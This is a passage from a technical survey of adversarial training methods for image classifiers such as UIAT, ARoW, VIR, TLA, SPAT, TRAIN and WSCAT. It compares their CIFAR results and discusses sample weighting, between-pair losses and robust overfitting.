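The same change would raise an image's "cat" probability from 0.43 to 0.54, correcting its label, but would raise a probability of 0.27 only to 0.37. Inverse examples can therefore correct targets that are slightly wrong, but a confidently misclassified image may remain a bad target.

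Running a second attack for every image takes a lot of computation, so the full method, UIAT, learns one helpful alteration per class and updates it with a single gradient step per mini-batch. UIAT also averages each target with those from earlier epochs to make it less noisy. When it computes the alterations, it adds a term that keeps the network's internal features for the inverse example close to those of the natural image and far from those of the adversarial counterpart.

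Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report these results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.80 | 51.40 | 47.68 |
| TRADES | 82.45 | 52.21 | 48.88 |
| MART | 82.20 | 53.94 | 48.04 |
| One inverse example per image | 83.97 | 53.98 | 48.33 |
| UIAT | 85.01 | 54.63 | 49.11 |

UIAT's main advantage over TRADES is 2.6 points of natural accuracy. Under AutoAttack, it leads by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on CIFAR-100, and trails by 0.2 on SVHN. The version with one inverse example per image, which tests the objection most directly, scores below TRADES under AutoAttack. The rest of UIAT's robustness comes from the additions.

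UIAT also differs from TRADES in the first term of the loss, because it applies cross-entropy to the counterpart instead of the natural sample. The ablation doesn't include a network trained with UIAT's loss but with the unaltered image as the target, which would isolate the effect of a better target. TRADES is more robust than UIAT under attacks stronger than 8/255, which are outside the range UIAT trains on.

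### ARoW

MART decides which pairs need a stronger within-pair term by looking at the natural sample. Yang, Kong and Kim look at the counterpart instead. Their method, anti-robust weighted regularization (ARoW), comes from a bound on the robust error:

$$\text{robust error} \le \text{natural error} + \Pr\big[\hat{y}(x) \neq \hat{y}(x') \text{ and } p_y(x') < \tfrac{1}{2}\big]$$

Here $x'$ is an alteration that changes the predicted label, if one exists. The bound differs from the one behind TRADES in its last condition. A changed label counts only when the true class has a probability below one half on the counterpart. Replacing each condition with a smooth function gives

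$$\ell(x) + 2c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x')\big)$$

where $\ell$ is a cross-entropy loss with label smoothing, which sets the target for the true class slightly below 1.

MART and ARoW look similar but can weight the same image very differently. Suppose the network gives the truck photograph a natural confidence of 0.80, which the attack lowers to 0.10. MART multiplies the KL term by 0.20 because the natural prediction was fairly confident, while ARoW multiplies it by 0.90 because the attack succeeded.

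Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method departs from their theory. The KL divergence is not an upper bound on the condition it replaces, as the drop from 0.51 to 0.49 illustrates, so the final loss no longer bounds the robust error.

Their experiments on a WideResNet-34-10 with CIFAR-10 favor ARoW all the same:

| Method | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.02 | 57.50 | 53.98 |
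| TRADES | 85.86 | 56.79 | 54.31 |
| MART | 83.17 | 57.84 | 51.84 |
| ARoW | 87.65 | 58.38 | 55.15 |

Yang and colleagues also checked which images benefit. They sorted the test images by how much confidence an ordinary adversarially trained network kept in the true class under attack, and counted how many in each group withstood a ten-step PGD attack:

| Confidence under attack | Robust with TRADES | Robust with ARoW | Gain |
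|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 317 | 357 | 40 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 945 | 1,008 | 63 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 969 | 1,027 | 58 |
| Above 0.7 | 3,524 | 3,529 | 5 |

The gains are mostly among vulnerable images, with no losses among resistant ones. GAIRAT's weights, in contrast, seem to have moved easy images closer to the decision boundary.

They also tried a third factor, the natural confidence $p_y(x)$, which is the opposite of MART's. The method with this factor beat MART by a wide margin and came close to ARoW. This supports the objection to misclassified targets, because the factor shrinks the within-pair term when the natural prediction is poor. The support is weaker if the new method, like ARoW, also uses a different classification loss from MART's.

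### VIR

Fakorede and colleagues combine the natural confidence and the effect of the attack in a method called vulnerability-aware instance reweighting, or VIR. The weight of a pair is

$$w = a\,e^{-g\,p_y(x)} \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) + b$$

The exponential factor is large when the network has little confidence in the natural sample, and the KL factor is large when the attack changes the prediction a lot. The constant $b$ sets a minimum weight.

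In VIR's weight, the KL divergence is only a number that multiplies a loss. TRADES training follows the gradient of the divergence and so moves the two predictions closer together, but VIR ignores that gradient when it computes the weight. A larger divergence therefore only means that the pair's loss is weighted more heavily. In VIR-AT, that loss is the cross-entropy on the counterpart. In VIR-TRADES, it is the within-pair term of TRADES, so the divergence is both a weight and a loss.

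The four photographs show how these rules differ. The natural confidences are made up to accompany the earlier examples, and the VIR-TRADES column uses the published settings $a = 8$, $g = 3$ and $b = 1.6$.

| Photograph | Natural confidence | Confidence after attack | KL divergence | MART factor | ARoW factor | VIR-TRADES weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
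| Truck | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.62 |
| Ship | 0.90 | 0.18 | 1.29 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 2.30 |
| Horse | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.61 |

MART gives the cat the largest factor. ARoW and VIR-TRADES favor the truck and the ship, whose predictions the attack changes most.

Fakorede and colleagues tested the two factors separately on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10:

| Weight | Natural | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
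|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On cross-entropy (VIR-AT)** | | | | |
| None | 84.12 | 51.58 | 51.75 | 47.92 |
| Confidence factor only | 84.35 | 54.50 | 49.61 | 45.48 |
| KL factor only | 83.90 | 51.17 | 51.90 | 47.95 |
| Full weight | 84.59 | 56.42 | 52.18 | 48.21 |
| **On the within-pair term (VIR-TRADES)** | | | | |
| None | 83.56 | 52.07 | 52.26 | 48.32 |
| Confidence factor only | 77.95 | 54.21 | 51.70 | 49.95 |
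| KL factor only | 86.59 | 49.71 | 49.65 | 46.77 |
| Full weight | 82.03 | 54.86 | 53.11 | 51.03 |

With the confidence factor alone, VIR-AT does better under PGD but worse under AutoAttack, as GAIRAT does. VIR-AT sets $g = 10$, which makes the factor very steep. An image with a natural confidence of 0.1 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one at 0.9.

In a further test without the minimum weight, multiplying the confidence factor by the KL factor raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.48% to 47.32%. Adding the minimum weight of 0.007 then raised it to 48.21%. The KL factor may help because it reduces the weight of images that the network misclassifies both with and without an attack, some of which may be mislabeled.

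VIR-AT's results are harder to interpret because, unlike GAIRAT and MAIL, its printed algorithm doesn't rescale weights to average 1. With the published settings, all four photographs would get weights between 0.007 and 0.011. If the code follows the algorithm, most images lose about 99% of their influence when weighting begins at epoch 76. For those images, this would act much like another large cut in the learning rate.

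### Weighting cross-entropy or the within-pair term

The MAIL and VIR experiments both apply one weighting rule to two different losses. Wang and colleagues did the same with GAIRAT's step-count weights. All of the following figures are AutoAttack accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Weighting rule | Loss that it multiplies | Unweighted | Weighted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step count | Cross-entropy | 44.90 | 36.32 | −8.58 |
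| Step count | TRADES within-pair term | 48.10 | 44.40 | −3.70 |
| MAIL | Cross-entropy | 44.90 | 44.22 | −0.68 |
| MAIL | TRADES within-pair term | 48.10 | 50.60 | +2.50 |
| VIR | Cross-entropy | 47.92 | 48.21 | +0.29 |
| VIR | TRADES within-pair term | 48.32 | 51.03 | +2.71 |

Under all three rules, weighting the within-pair term works 2.4 to 4.9 points better than weighting cross-entropy. One plausible reason is that TRADES keeps an unweighted classification loss on every natural sample, so an easy image can lose nearly all of its weight in the within-pair term and still push the network toward a confident, correct prediction. GAIRAT and MAIL-AT have no second, unweighted loss.

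The within-pair term doesn't make up for a bad weighting rule, as the step-count results show. The gains also vary by network and dataset. On a WideResNet-32-10, MAIL-TRADES scored 53.90% under AutoAttack and plain TRADES scored 53.40%, a difference not much larger than the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-100, MAIL-TRADES scored 24.80% and TRADES scored 24.90%. On SVHN, MAIL-TRADES gained 3.4 points but lost 4.0 points of natural accuracy.

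### Stronger regularization as an explanation

Weighting the within-pair term can also make it stronger overall. After the burn-in period, VIR-TRADES multiplies a coefficient of 5 by a weight of at least 1.6, so its effective coefficient is at least 8 for every pair. The TRADES baseline on ResNet-18 uses 4. Part of VIR-TRADES's gain may therefore come from stronger regularization rather than from treating samples unequally. This is an inference from the published settings, because Fakorede and colleagues did not report a TRADES network with a constant coefficient of 8.

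Another of their tests comes close to it. They lowered $a$ from 8 to 1, which makes the weights nearly equal. The truck's weight would fall from 2.62 to 1.73, and the horse's would stay at about 1.6. This version still scored 50.08% under AutoAttack, 1.76 points above plain TRADES, so nearly two-thirds of the 2.71-point gain remains when the weights hardly differ between samples.

The ablation supports the same conclusion. The KL factor is small for most pairs, so using it alone weakens the within-pair term. With that factor alone, natural accuracy rose by 3.0 points and accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.6, much as one would expect from a lower coefficient. On a WideResNet-34-10, where the baseline's coefficient is 6 and so closer to 8, VIR-TRADES gained only 1.46 points.

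Other results are harder to explain by strength alone. Raising the minimum weight from 1.6 to 2.0 lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 50.56%. On TinyImageNet, VIR-TRADES improved natural accuracy by 2.1 points and robust accuracy by 1.9, whereas a higher coefficient usually lowers natural accuracy. Timing may matter too, because VIR-TRADES strengthens the term only after epoch 75, around the first cut in the learning rate.

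MAIL-TRADES is a less fair test than its average weight of 1 and coefficient of 5 suggest. When the largest weights go to the pairs with the largest divergences, the KL term gets stronger even though the weights average 1. For the four photographs, MAIL's weights would raise the total KL term by about a third. Wang and colleagues also don't state the coefficient of their TRADES baseline, and MAIL-TRADES's natural accuracy was 2.2 points lower than that baseline's.

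ARoW offers the cleanest evidence that treating pairs unequally helps. Yang and colleagues trained TRADES with a coefficient of 6 and ARoW with $c = 3$, both without label smoothing. ARoW multiplies the KL term by $2c = 6$ and by a factor of at most 1, so no pair gets a larger multiplier than it would in TRADES. ARoW still scored 55.01% under AutoAttack, against 54.31% for TRADES, and its natural accuracy was 1.0 point higher. A poorly chosen coefficient for TRADES is unlikely to be the reason, because ARoW gave a better combination of natural and robust accuracy across the range of coefficients they tried. Its 0.70-point advantage under AutoAttack is about half of what VIR-TRADES gained on the same type of network.

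## Relationships between different pairs

The within-pair terms of TRADES, MART and ARoW never measure how close an adversarial counterpart is to any other image. Methods that do measure this usually use representations. A representation is the list of numbers, often several hundred, that a network computes for an image just before its last layer turns them into logits. Images the network treats as similar have representations that are close together.

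Suppose representations had only two numbers, and the network placed a natural cat at (1, 0) and a natural dog at (0.6, 0.5). An attack might move the cat to (0.8, 0.3) or to (1.2, −0.3). Both points are 0.36 from the natural cat, so a penalty on the distance within the pair is the same for both. But the first point is 0.28 from the dog, while the second is 1.0 from it. A between-pair term, which compares members of different pairs, can therefore have different values for the two points.

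The KL divergence in TRADES also barely distinguishes the two points. Suppose the last layer computes each class's logit as the dot product of the representation and that class's weights, which are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.5) for "dog". The probability of "cat" is then 0.60 for the natural cat, 0.54 at the first point and 0.65 at the second. The divergence is 0.0064 at the first point and 0.0062 at the second, so TRADES would penalize a move away from the dog almost as much as a move toward it.

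The classification loss differs between the two points, at 0.61 and 0.43, because the last layer's weights already represent each class as a whole. The extra information from a between-pair term is therefore limited to individual images, such as a dog that lies unusually close to the cats. With only two classes, an attack is also unlikely to produce the second point, since the loss there is below the natural cat's 0.51. With ten classes, an attack could move the cat away from the dogs and toward the trucks.

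### The possible comparisons

Two pairs have four members, which allows two comparisons within pairs and four between them. What a loss should do with a between-pair comparison depends on whether the two images belong to the same class:

| Members compared | Cat and another cat | Cat and dog |
|---|---|---|
| Two natural samples | Pull them together, or preserve their distance | Keep them apart |
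| One natural sample and the other's counterpart | Pull the altered cat toward the other natural cat | Keep the altered cat away from the natural dog |
| Two counterparts | Give altered cats similar representations | Keep altered cats and altered dogs from mixing |

The middle row covers two comparisons, because either image can be the altered one. A mini-batch of $m$ pairs allows $m$ comparisons within pairs and $2m(m-1)$ between different pairs, which is 128 and 32,512 when $m = 128$.

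A triplet loss uses three images at a time: an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ from the same class and a negative $n$ from another class. With a distance $D$ between representations and a margin $\alpha$ (not the step size of PGD), it is

$$\big[D(a,p) - D(a,n) + \alpha\big]_+$$

The loss is zero when the negative is at least $\alpha$ farther from the anchor than the positive is. If the altered cat is the anchor, the natural cat is the positive, the dog is the negative and the margin $\alpha$ is 0.03, the loss is 0.36 − 0.28 + 0.03 = 0.11 at the first point and zero at the second.

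A contrastive loss compares the anchor with many images at once:

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(a,p)}}{\sum_{n} e^{s(a,n)}}$$

where $s$ is a measure of similarity and the sum includes the positive. If similarity is minus the distance, and the natural cat and the dog are the only images in the sum, the loss is 0.73 at the first point and 0.42 at the second. Unlike the triplet loss, it never reaches zero, so it keeps pushing images apart that are already well separated.

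Supervised contrastive losses treat every image with the same label as the anchor as a positive. Versions without labels use only altered copies of the anchor as positives, so if the anchor is a cat, an image of another cat counts as a negative. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?* (2025) cites a theoretical result that the contrastive loss is, under certain conditions, an upper bound on the expected supervised loss. This is one reason to expect training without labels to help a later classifier.

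Researchers have used both triplet and contrastive losses to improve robustness. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training with Triplet Loss* (2019) applies a triplet loss to the last layer's output. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2024) combines a supervised contrastive loss with cross-entropy, and *C-LEAD* (2025) is another contrastive defense.

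### INPACT

INPACT, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, regularizes relationships both within pairs and between them. The following loss illustrates the general idea, but it is not INPACT's own formula:

$$\ell(x_i') + a\,D(x_i, x_i') + b\,\Big[D(x_i', x_i) - \min_{j:\,y_j \neq y_i} D(x_i', x_j) + \alpha\Big]_+$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two images' representations. The term with coefficient $a$ depends only on the pair itself, while the term with coefficient $b$ also depends on the nearest natural sample $x_j$ from another class. The $a$ term is the same for both altered cats, but the $b$ term penalizes only the one near the dog.

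To find out whether comparisons between pairs help, an experimenter would need to train networks with neither the within-pair term nor the between-pair term, with each alone, and with both. Otherwise, a gain could come from the within-pair term or from more regularization.

### Which samples to push apart

In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) plotted the representations of attacked images and found that attacks move them toward the wrong class. In an undefended network, attacked images of trucks landed in the middle of the natural images of birds. Ordinary adversarial training separated some of the attacked images from the natural ones, but most still lay inside the wrong class.

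Triplet loss adversarial training (TLA) uses the adversarial counterpart of a natural image as the anchor. The positive is another natural image from the correct class, and the negative is one from a different class. For each anchor, TLA searches a pool of images for the nearest negative. It measures distance by the angle between representations. The training loss is the sum of the triplet loss, the cross-entropy on the adversarial counterpart, and a small penalty on the size of the representations. The training attack still maximizes only the classification loss.

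Mao and colleagues tested TLA on CIFAR-10 using the same WideResNet design as Mądry and colleagues. They ran PGD-20 from one random starting point and then from 20. Croce and Hein later tested two of the networks with AutoAttack:

| Training method | Natural | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.14 | 45.72 | 45.21 | 44.04 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 89.79 | 48.50 | 45.98 | – |
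| TLA with random negatives | 81.02 | 49.94 | 45.55 | – |
| TLA with nearest negatives | 86.21 | 51.59 | 50.03 | 47.41 |

TLA's lead over ordinary training falls from 4.8 points to 3.4 when the test changes from PGD with 20 starts to AutoAttack, which is a much better result than GAIRAT's.

The choice of negative appears to be crucial. With random negatives, TLA leads ordinary training by 4.2 points under PGD with one start but by only 0.3 points with 20 starts. A random dog image is usually so far from an altered cat image that the triplet loss is already zero, so the network learns nothing from it. The nearest dog image is more likely to violate the margin and give a nonzero loss.

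TLA seems to move altered images toward their true class more than it moves them away from the class they are mistaken for. Mao and colleagues measured the average distance between altered images and natural images of their true class, divided by the typical distance within that class. This ratio fell from 1.34 with ordinary training to 1.19 with TLA. The corresponding ratio for misclassified altered images and the class they were mistaken for rose only from 1.05 to 1.09. The comparison is rough because both ratios depend on how tightly each class clusters, which the triplet loss can change.

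Another approach is to look for similar classes rather than nearby images. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, Hou, Han and Li (2023) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with untargeted PGD. The classifier then classified almost half of the altered dog images as cats and more than 40% of the altered cat images as dogs. Similar classes had become each other's targets, though the attack didn't assign any. Hou and colleagues call such classes hard-class pairs.

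The gradient of the cross-entropy loss explains this pattern. It pushes hardest toward the most likely wrong classes, and for most cat images "dog" is far more likely than "truck". Hou and colleagues formalize this explanation by assuming a perfect classifier and omitting the push away from the true class. But if the classifier gave the true class a probability of exactly one, every other probability would be zero and the gradient would vanish. The full gradient supports their conclusion without that assumption.

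Their method, SPAT (self-paced adversarial training), treats the last layer's weights for a class as the class's prototype. It scales both prototypes and representations to fixed lengths, so that only the angle $\theta_j$ between an image and each prototype matters. SPAT then multiplies the logits by

$$g_{\text{true}} = 1 - \cos\theta_y + \beta, \qquad g_j = \cos\theta_j + \beta$$

where $\beta = 0.2$. A wrong class gets a larger factor the closer its prototype is to the image.

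Suppose an image of a cat has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the "cat" prototype, 0.6 with "dog" and 0.1 with "truck". With SPAT's default representation length of 5, the ordinary logits are 4.0, 3.0 and 0.5, and "cat" has a probability of 0.72. SPAT multiplies these logits by factors of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3, which gives 1.6, 2.4 and 0.15 and lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.29. If training treats the factors as constants, the push away from the "dog" prototype nearly doubles, while the push away from "truck" stays about the same.

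SPAT also changes the within-pair term. Alongside the KL divergence, it adds a penalty for each class $j$:

$$\sum_j \left[p_j(x) \log \frac{p_j(x)}{p_j(x')}\right]^2$$

Squaring prevents a rise in one class's probability from canceling a fall in another's. This new within-pair penalty accounts for most of SPAT's gain. A ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-20 was 54.58% without the new penalty or the hard-class factors, 56.14% with only the factors, 58.74% with only the penalty and 59.56% with both.

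Much of this gain disappears under AutoAttack. Hou and colleagues report 58.33% for SPAT and 51.82% for TRADES under PGD-20, but 48.09% and 47.32% under AutoAttack. Their baseline for ordinary adversarial training is harder to trust, because it scores higher under AutoAttack (46.90%) than under PGD-100 (45.73%).

SPAT compares images with prototypes, not with other images, so it doesn't measure whether an altered cat image lies near a particular dog image. Its results are best seen as evidence about relationships between classes, and that evidence is modest. The factors for similar classes add 0.8 to 1.6 points under PGD, and the ablation does not include AutoAttack.

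### Whether pulling samples together erases useful differences

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) points out that ordinary adversarial training gives an image and its adversarial version the same label, but doesn't teach the network that the adversarial version is more similar to its original than to other images in that class. Adding a loss term that pulls the two together teaches the network this. A supervised contrastive loss can undo the effect by pulling an adversarial image of a tabby toward every other cat as strongly as toward the original tabby.

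Making a network ignore too many differences could also create new errors. *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022) considers attacks that change what an image shows without changing the network's prediction. Its loss has one triplet term to defend against ordinary adversarial attacks and another to defend against these invariance attacks.

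Mi, Tang and colleagues (2024) raise a different concern in *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation*. An adversarial sample often lies far from its true class, so pulling it and its natural counterpart together may drag the natural sample away from that class too.

As evidence, they trained TRADES on CIFAR-100 with coefficients from 1 to 6. They then predicted each test image's class from the labels of the training images with the most similar representations. These predictions became less accurate as the coefficient increased. They interpret this as damage to the natural samples' topology, meaning the pattern of which images are neighbors.

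This measure provides little information beyond natural accuracy. For a network trained only on natural samples, the measure was 77.07% and natural accuracy was 77.39%. For TRADES, the two figures were 52.57% and 56.50%. A network with poorly separated classes would score badly on both, whatever caused the poor separation.

Their method, TRAIN, provides a more direct test. It trains two networks side by side, a standard one on natural samples and a robust one on their counterparts. For each image $j$ in a mini-batch, it computes how strongly every other image $i$ counts as a neighbor:

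$$p_{i|j} = \frac{2 - (d_{ij} - \rho_j)}{\sum_{k \neq j} \big(2 - (d_{kj} - \rho_j)\big)}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between the representations of images $i$ and $j$, and $\rho_j$ is the distance from image $j$ to its nearest neighbor. TRAIN computes these shares for natural samples in the standard network and for their counterparts in the robust network. It then adds a loss that penalizes the robust network for differences between the two sets of shares.

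For example, suppose three natural samples are at distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 from an image of a cat in the standard network, which gives them shares of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. If their counterparts are at distances of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 in the robust network, the shares are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. The loss would train the robust network to place the first image closer to the cat than the second, as in the standard network. TRAIN can thus pull some images of one class together while preserving the distance between others.

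Mi and colleagues compared several ways of using relationships on CIFAR-100:

| Training method | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 60.44 | 24.81 |
| Supervised contrastive loss | 57.18 | 25.76 |
| Ordinary training, plus matching distances directly | 64.00 | 24.92 |
| Ordinary training, plus TRAIN | 66.39 | 25.81 |
| Same, with the standard network trained in advance | 65.15 | 24.91 |

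The supervised contrastive loss improves robustness about as much as TRAIN, but it lowers natural accuracy by 3.3 points, while TRAIN raises it by 6.0. Pulling whole classes together may erase differences that help the network recognize new images. The comparison doesn't prove this, because TRAIN also learns from a standard network and the contrastive method doesn't. Even learning from a standard network trained in advance gives most of TRAIN's gain in natural accuracy, though it adds only 0.1 points under AutoAttack.

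TLA's results are also inconclusive on this question. On TinyImageNet, its natural accuracy is 40.89%, compared with 44.77% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy drops by only 0.9 points in the main comparison, and another of Mao and colleagues' TLA networks scored 88.32%, above the ordinary baseline.

### Other images as part of the attack

A between-pair term can also change how the attack makes counterparts. In *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025) argue that ordinary attacks alter only some of an image's non-robust features, so the network can keep relying on the rest. Non-robust features are patterns that help predict the label but that a small alteration can change.

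Their method, WSCAT, looks for the alteration that maximizes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) + \beta\,\ell_{\text{con}}(x')$$

where $\ell_{\text{con}}$ is a contrastive loss with the counterpart as the anchor. Its positives are all the images in the mini-batch that the network currently assigns to the same class as $x$, including $x$ itself. The attack tries to make an altered cat unlike everything the network calls a cat. Training then lowers the same quantity and so pulls the altered cat back toward those images.

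Because the positives come from predictions, WSCAT can use unlabeled images. Zhang, Wu and Yang kept only 4,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels and used a separately trained network to guess the others. They compared WSCAT with RST, an earlier method that also uses guessed labels, on a WideResNet-28-10:

| Training method | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labeled images only | 58.95 | 25.44 |
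| WSCAT, labeled images only | 62.82 | 30.00 |
| RST | 73.22 | 42.94 |
| WSCAT with labels guessed as in RST | 76.65 | 48.00 |
| WSCAT with positives chosen by guessed label | 79.04 | 50.77 |
| WSCAT with only the image's own natural sample as positive | 80.72 | 51.20 |
| WSCAT | 80.93 | 52.23 |

WSCAT beats RST by 9.3 points under AutoAttack, but 4.2 of these come from better guesses of the missing labels. The remaining 5.1 points are a better estimate of the contrastive loss's effect. The comparison on labeled images alone involves no guessed labels and gives a similar lead of 4.6 points over TRADES.

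Adding other images from the predicted class as positives contributes 1.0 point. This doesn't measure the whole effect of comparing different pairs, because the version whose only positive is the image's own natural sample still uses the rest of the mini-batch as negatives. Choosing positives by fixed, guessed labels works slightly worse than using no other positives. The benefit of pulling samples together may therefore depend on choosing suitable ones, and here the current network's predictions worked better than fixed guesses.

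The advantage may also be smaller when labels are plentiful. With 4,000 labels, WSCAT led TRADES by 6.0 points under a one-step attack. With all 50,000 labels, the lead was only 0.5 points on the same type of network, but 3.8 points on a ResNet-50.

### Cost and the makeup of mini-batches

Comparing representations takes little computation once the network has produced them. The 32,512 comparisons among 128 pairs need only simple arithmetic on lists of several hundred numbers, while a ten-step attack runs the whole network forward and backward ten times. TRAIN lengthens an epoch of TRADES from 1,079 to 1,109 seconds, even though it also trains a second network. WSCAT takes 5 minutes 15 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, one second more than RST.

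Training with TLA takes longer because it runs extra images through the network to find close negatives. One training step took 1.80 seconds with random negatives, 2.69 with a pool of 500 images and 5.99 with a pool of 2,000. Mao and colleagues conclude that pools of 500 to 1,000 work best, because harder negatives from larger pools hurt robustness. But under PGD-20 with one start, accuracy for pools of 250 to 2,000 stayed between 50.2% and 51.2%. The network with a pool of 500 scored 50.46% in this test, while the TLA network in their main comparison, also with a pool of 500, scored 51.59%. Two networks with the same stated pool size therefore differed as much as networks with different pool sizes.

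Mini-batches limit which relationships a method can use, especially when there are many classes. In a random mini-batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, each image has about 13 others from its own class. On CIFAR-100 the average is 1.3, and more than a quarter of images have none. If the network's predictions are similarly spread over the classes, WSCAT often has only the image's own natural sample as a positive.

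Negatives have a similar problem. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, TLA's negatives came from pools of 50 images. Such a pool has only about a one in five chance of containing any image from the class that an attack is moving toward. This may be one reason TLA gained just 1.2 points there under PGD with 20 starts. Even that gain is uncertain, because Mao and colleagues started TLA training from an adversarially trained network, which gave it additional training.

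TRAIN appears less sensitive to mini-batch size. On CIFAR-100, its AutoAttack accuracy was 25.81%, 26.07% and 25.41% with mini-batches of 128, 256 and 384 images. TRAIN compares all the images in a mini-batch regardless of class, so it works without any particular class being present. Its neighbor shares are also quite even, since the nearest image can get at most twice the share of an image whose representation is at a right angle. Missing a few close neighbors therefore changes the loss relatively little.

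### Separating the between-pair term from other changes

Mao and colleagues varied the weight on TLA's triplet loss using MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 increased accuracy under PGD-100 from 94.82% to 96.96%. The result at zero is identical to their result for ordinary adversarial training, so that network probably also lacked TLA's penalty on the size of representations. The comparison between random and nearest negatives is more informative, because both versions have the same terms and differ only in which images they push apart. Neither test shows how much TLA would gain from pulling alone.

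TRAIN's experiments come closest to the four-way comparison that INPACT's premise calls for. TRAIN adds a between-pair term to either ordinary adversarial training or TRADES. All of these networks are WideResNet-34-10s:

| Terms in the loss | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 natural | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (ordinary training) | 86.69 | 48.95 | 60.44 | 24.81 |
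| Within-pair (TRADES) | 84.42 | 51.91 | 56.50 | 26.87 |
| Between-pair (TRAIN) | 88.85 | 50.89 | 66.39 | 25.81 |
| Both | 87.30 | 53.09 | 65.28 | 28.25 |

The between-pair term adds 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack when used without a within-pair term, and 1.2 to 1.4 points when used with one. The two terms therefore seem to improve robustness in partly different ways. The between-pair term also raises natural accuracy by more than TRADES lowers it.

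These gains may be slightly overstated because Mi and colleagues copied the TRADES figures from another paper. When they ran TRADES in their own code, by setting the weight of TRAIN's term to zero, it scored higher on CIFAR-100 than the copied figures, by 1.5 points in natural accuracy and 0.6 points under PGD-20. They did not report AutoAttack accuracy for that network. All of their experiments used a single random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

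A more serious problem is that TRAIN adds a second network. The robust network might benefit from any information about how a standard network treats natural samples, even information that doesn't concern relationships between pairs. Learnable boundary guided adversarial training (LBGAT) helps to distinguish this benefit from the effect of pair relationships. It also trains a standard network alongside the robust one, but it only matches the robust network's logits for each adversarial counterpart to the standard network's logits for the same natural sample.

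LBGAT combined with TRADES, under the same training settings as in the table above, reaches 53.14% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 29.34% on CIFAR-100. It is as robust as TRADES with TRAIN on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points more robust on CIFAR-100, even though it does not compare pairs. Its natural accuracy is about five points lower on both datasets. Adding TRAIN to this combination changed accuracy under AutoAttack by −0.15 to +1.15 points across two training setups and both datasets, but raised natural accuracy by 2.2 to 6.5 points. Help from the standard network could explain much of TRAIN's extra robustness, while the relationships between pairs have a clearer effect on natural accuracy.

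## When emphasis on hard samples harms generalization

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. The fall usually begins around the first cut in the learning rate. Zhang, Hong and Zhao (2023), in *Memorization Weights for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its robust accuracy fell from 52.81% at the best checkpoint to 45.30% at the last, while its natural accuracy fell only from 85.30% to 84.61%.

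Early stopping avoids most of the loss in generalization but doesn't explain why it happens. In some explanations the cause is too little training on vulnerable samples, and in others it is too much training on hard ones. These explanations seem to imply opposite ways of weighting samples.

### Samples that training sacrifices

On GAIRAT's hypothesis, easy samples crowd out the vulnerable ones late in training. Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, propose another way for vulnerable samples to lose out. They measure a sample's vulnerability by how much an attack raises its loss:

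$$\mathrm{AV}(x) = \ell(x') - \ell(x)$$

Training lowers the average loss, and the average can fall while some samples get worse. Suppose two samples each have a vulnerability of 1.0. One update lowers both to 0.7, for a total of 1.4. Another lowers one to 0.1 and raises the other to 1.2, for a total of 1.3. If the natural losses are the same in both cases, training favors the second update. Li and Spratling call this trade-off between samples the "robust shortcut". They expect it to be more common when the training attack is imperfect. If the attack moves a pixel value in the wrong direction, a steeper gradient at that pixel lowers the training loss, so training can increase the network's vulnerability there.

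As a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, average vulnerability rose for the most vulnerable 10% of training images and fell below zero for the least vulnerable 10%. At the most robust checkpoint, PGD-50 could change the prediction for about 20% of the training images within the usual perturbation limit, and for about 5% within a third of that limit. About half the images withstood twice the usual perturbation in the direction PGD found. For 14%, no perturbation in that direction changed the prediction, although one in another direction might have.

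To test whether this unevenness causes robust overfitting, Li and Spratling took an adversarially trained network and trained it for 10 more epochs. They added a penalty for the most vulnerable 10% of each mini-batch:

$$\ell(x') + \eta\,\|z(x') - z(x)\|_2^2$$

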